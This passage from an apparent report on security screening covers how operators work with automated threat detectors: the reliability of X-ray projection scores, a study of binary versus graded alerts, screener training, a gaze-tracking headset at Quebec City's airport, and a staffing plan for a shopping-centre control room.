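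r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of a score and r_k is the reliability of a score based on k times as many projections. If 100 projections give a reliability of 0.7, then 200 give 0.82 and 20 give only 0.32. With only 20, about two thirds of the variation between screeners' scores is chance.

The number of projections needed also grew as hit rates rose. To reach the recommended reliability of 0.8, each screener needed 159 projections in the first half-year of the study and 324 in the last. By then, 82% of screeners had seen fewer than that. The average hit rate had passed 90%, so most scores bunched near the top and were hard to tell apart. Screeners may have become better at the job or remembered the images, and the data cannot show which. Either way, Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

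The best evidence that the scores reflect performance on real threats comes from 1,184 covert tests with real prohibited articles. Screeners passed 79% of them. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above average on projections had about 46% higher odds of passing, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores therefore help identify who needs training, but cannot predict whether a screener will catch a particular bomb.

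Projection can even create a new kind of mistake. When a screener flags a suspected threat and learns that it was not a projection, the screener may conclude that the bag is safe, although a real bomb would produce the same message. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests, which also cover bag searches and pat-downs. In *Simulating for real*, Walter proposes security drills, in which staff meet covert practice cases during ordinary work and can reflect on their mistakes in a psychologically safe setting. Drills take more organising than projected images, but they test whether staff respond properly to a threat as well as notice it.

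### Simple and graded alerts

A simple alert looks the same whether the detector's score was far above the threshold or only just above it. Graded alerts show the difference, which should help operators decide where to look most carefully.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested this in a simulated subway checkpoint. Students had nine seconds to inspect each bag, and 30% of the bags contained a knife, gun or other forbidden article. They used three formats for 100 images each:

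- Binary alerts said "Danger" or "Safe".
- Graded alerts added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for doubtful cases.
- Automated decisions hid the images that the detector judged safe, as in alarm-only viewing, so students checked only those marked "Danger".

The detector was right about 70%, 80% or 90% of images, with six students at each level.

| Detector's accuracy | d′, detector alone | d′, students with binary alerts | Better detection: binary or graded? | Most trusted format |
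|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | about 1.8 | No significant difference | Graded, on three of five scales |
| 80% | 1.68 | about 2.4 | No significant difference | Binary |
| 90% | 2.56 | about 2.8 | Binary (d′ with graded alerts was 1.87) | Automated decisions |

Zhou recommends graded alerts for less accurate detectors, and binary alerts or automated decisions for accurate ones. The detection results support only the advice to use binary alerts with a 90% accurate detector. At 70% accuracy, the only support for graded alerts comes from interviews and trust ratings, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Zhou left automated decisions out of the detection comparison because they hide images from the operator, which changes the task. Students with the most accurate detector liked automated decisions, but the experiment does not show how many threats they would have missed that way.

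The result at 90% is odd, because graded alerts contain all the information in binary ones. A student who treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" would have done no worse than with binary alerts. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion. The group had only six people, so chance may also have played a part. Zhou recruited 21 students but analysed 18. One was excluded for being less accurate than the detector, which makes human help look more useful than it is, and Zhou does not explain what happened to the other two.

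The labels would also be correct less often if threats were rarer. With the most accurate detector, "Danger" was correct 89% of the time and "Warning" 43%. If only 1% of bags contained a prohibited item, the same detector's "Danger" would be correct about 16% of the time and its "Warning" less than 2%. Screeners might soon stop looking closely at warnings. A buyer should therefore test graded alerts with a realistic proportion of threats, which costs little but takes many more images.

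### Teaching screeners about the detector

Operators who know what a detector can and cannot recognise should be better at spotting its mistakes. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, randomly gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about a detector of prohibited articles. The screeners then took a knowledge test and tried to explain why the detector had been right or wrong about particular X-ray images.

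Participants with detailed information knew more facts about the detector, but their explanations were no better and they did not trust it more. The trial had only 16 or 17 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The difference would have had to be about one standard deviation for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Still, the result agrees with the experiment in which learning why their detector made mistakes did not help students detect more weapons.

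Among screeners with detailed information, those who enjoyed using technology tended to trust the detector more. The researchers suggest that the same facts may raise some people's trust and lower that of others. Whether people trust the detector in the right cases matters more, but a general trust rating cannot measure this.

Staufer and colleagues propose discussing examples of the detector's decisions with screeners, or letting them practise with it. The extra cost could be small where screeners already train regularly. A security company's quality officer told CASRA in an interview that screeners in Germany must practise on X-ray images for 20 minutes a week. Trainers could use some of that time for images the detector got wrong, then test screeners on new images.

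### A headset that tracks the operator's eyes

A camera operator who is also answering calls and writing reports will neglect some of the feeds. Scantracker is an experimental aid for this problem. It runs on a Microsoft HoloLens 2, a headset that adds graphics to the wearer's view and records where they look about 30 times a second. Yellow chevrons flash around a feed the operator has ignored, and an orange bar slowly extends around one they have watched for too long. If their eye movements suggest fading attention, a small picture of a clipboard and a cup of coffee prompts them to close their eyes for ten seconds.

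*Gaze-aware support for security surveillance* (Marois, Lafond and Tremblay, 2026) tested a gaze-aware headset in the operations centre of Quebec City's airport, where the video wall shows 60 camera feeds. Four operators used the headset in 13 sessions, and six others worked 12 sessions without it. Sessions averaged about an hour. Workload was low in both groups, at 2.7 out of 10 with the headset and 2.1 without it, and the difference could be due to chance.

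Operators rated the warnings about neglected cameras 4.0 out of 10 for usefulness on average, the attention warnings 3.6 and the warnings about staring 2.3. Participants in an earlier laboratory study had rated them 7.0, 5.0 and 5.5. One airport operator became more conscious of checking the cameras. Another concentrated less on paperwork because they were "constantly waiting for other notifications", and one found it disruptive to be prompted about one camera while studying another. Operators also complained about the headset's weight and its tinted visor.

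The field test did not measure whether operators noticed more incidents. In an earlier simulation with up to six feeds, Scantracker sped up people's visual search but did not improve detection. Marois and colleagues also describe a similar but more successful aid that highlighted neglected maps in a simulated search and rescue task. Its users rescued more targets, especially when they supervised more than six semi-autonomous agents. Such aids may therefore be most useful to operators who have too much to watch.

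The objections concern other ways an employer could use the data. A gaze record shows every glance at a phone, a colleague or the clock, and a manager could use it in a disciplinary case. Operators who feared this might sweep their eyes across every feed to pass the software's checks without taking anything in. The fear could also add to their distress, as other close monitoring at work can.

An employer could reduce these risks by keeping use voluntary, showing the prompts only to the wearer and deleting the gaze data after each session. Operators in Quebec could choose when to wear the headset and which prompts to switch off. But the intrusion is hard to justify without evidence that operators detect more incidents with the headset.

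### Authority and the number of alerts

Improving operators' attention achieves little if the wrong person can cancel an alert or if nobody learns that it was cancelled. Who should be allowed to cancel an alert depends on the response it triggers. Experiments with screeners support removing their power to cancel explosives alerts when the response is a bag search, but somebody must be able to stop an armed police response.

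A cancellation should go to everyone who received the alert, by the same channel, and they should confirm that they have read it. A simpler option is to send nothing outside the control room until an operator has reviewed the alert. If Baltimore County had done this, Kenwood's principal would not have received the alert that safety staff cancelled. The disadvantage is delay, which would have been about two minutes in that case.

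The number of alerts one person can judge depends on how long an alert may wait as well as how long it takes to review. Let t be the average review time in minutes and W the longest acceptable average wait. In the simple queue model used earlier for cyber security, one operator can handle at most

60 × W / (t × (W + t))

alerts an hour. If reviews take two minutes and alerts may wait two minutes on average, the limit is 15 an hour. If reviews take four minutes, it falls to five. Doubling the review time therefore cuts the limit by two thirds. An operator at the limit is busy for only half of the hour in the first case and a third of it in the second, which may look like overstaffing to a manager who counts only minutes of work.

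### A plan for a small control room

Suppose a shopping centre runs a control room with 40 cameras for 16 hours a day. Most of the inputs below are invented, and a manager would need to replace them with local measurements.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert rate | 12 an hour on average, 24 at peak times | Assumption |
| Review time | 2 minutes per alert | Assumption |
| Longest acceptable average wait | 2 minutes | Assumption |
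| Operators on duty | 3, with 2 in the room at any time | Calculated for the peak, plus relief for breaks |
| Employees | 10 | Calculated, assuming five shifts a week and 15% absence |
| Break pattern | 40 minutes at the screens, then 20 away | Assumption, guided by X-ray studies |
| Test alerts | 1 per operator per shift, about 3% of alerts | Calculated to give about 100 per person in six months |
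| Staged events | 1 a week | Assumption |

At 12 alerts an hour, one operator is busy 40% of the time and alerts wait 80 seconds on average. At 24 an hour, the average wait with one operator would be eight minutes, which is too long if someone is forcing a door. A second operator would cut the wait to about 23 seconds. The room therefore needs two operators, and a third to cover breaks.

The three operators rotate, each spending 20 minutes watching the live cameras, then 20 judging alerts, then 20 on patrol or resting. The person who moves from the cameras to the alerts already knows what has been happening, so someone in the room is informed after every handover. Operators may ask to swap early. Two eight-hour shifts a day with three people each make 42 individual shifts a week, which is enough work for 8.4 employees, or ten after allowing for absence.

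To stay within the assumed alert rate, a detector that assesses footage in ten-second clips can mark only about one clip in 1,200, because 40 cameras produce 14,400 clips an hour. If it marked 1% of clips, it would produce 144 alerts an hour, which would take nearly five hours to review. The manager would then have to raise the threshold, monitor fewer cameras or look for fewer kinds of event.

Test alerts use stored clips of known events, and the software reveals each test as soon as the operator decides, before anyone sends a guard. Each employee works about 109 shifts in six months, and so receives as many tests. That should give a usable score if the findings on X-ray images also hold for video clips, which is another assumption. The tests also let operators see threats more often. Marois and colleagues cite an estimate that an operator in a local police station meets one critical incident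 every four days. At that rate, one in 768 of this room's alerts would be critical. With the tests, about one in 32 would show a threat.

Test alerts cannot reveal events that the detector misses, so once a week a supervisor stages a harmless event, such as abandoning a bag, and records whether the detector raised an alert, whether an operator noticed, and whether the message reached the right guard. Twenty-six such events in six months are too few to score individuals. Even for the whole control room, a success rate of about 80% would have a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. But the records would still show which step failed each time.

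The operator on alert duty may cancel ordinary alerts or send a guard to look. For a possible gun, both operators in the room judge the image separately and call the police if they agree that it is a gun. If they disagree, they check another camera first. Requiring agreement can delay the call when the gun is real. If each operator would recognise 90% of real guns and their errors were independent, both would recognise only 81%. Either operator may therefore call at once on new evidence, such as a witness's report. The caller tells the police if the sighting came from software. If the sighting proves false, the caller telephones the dispatcher and records who took the message.

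Review time is the most important assumption to check. If alerts took four minutes to review instead of two, the average wait at peak times would be about seven minutes, even with two operators sharing the work. A manager could time a week of reviews before hiring anyone.
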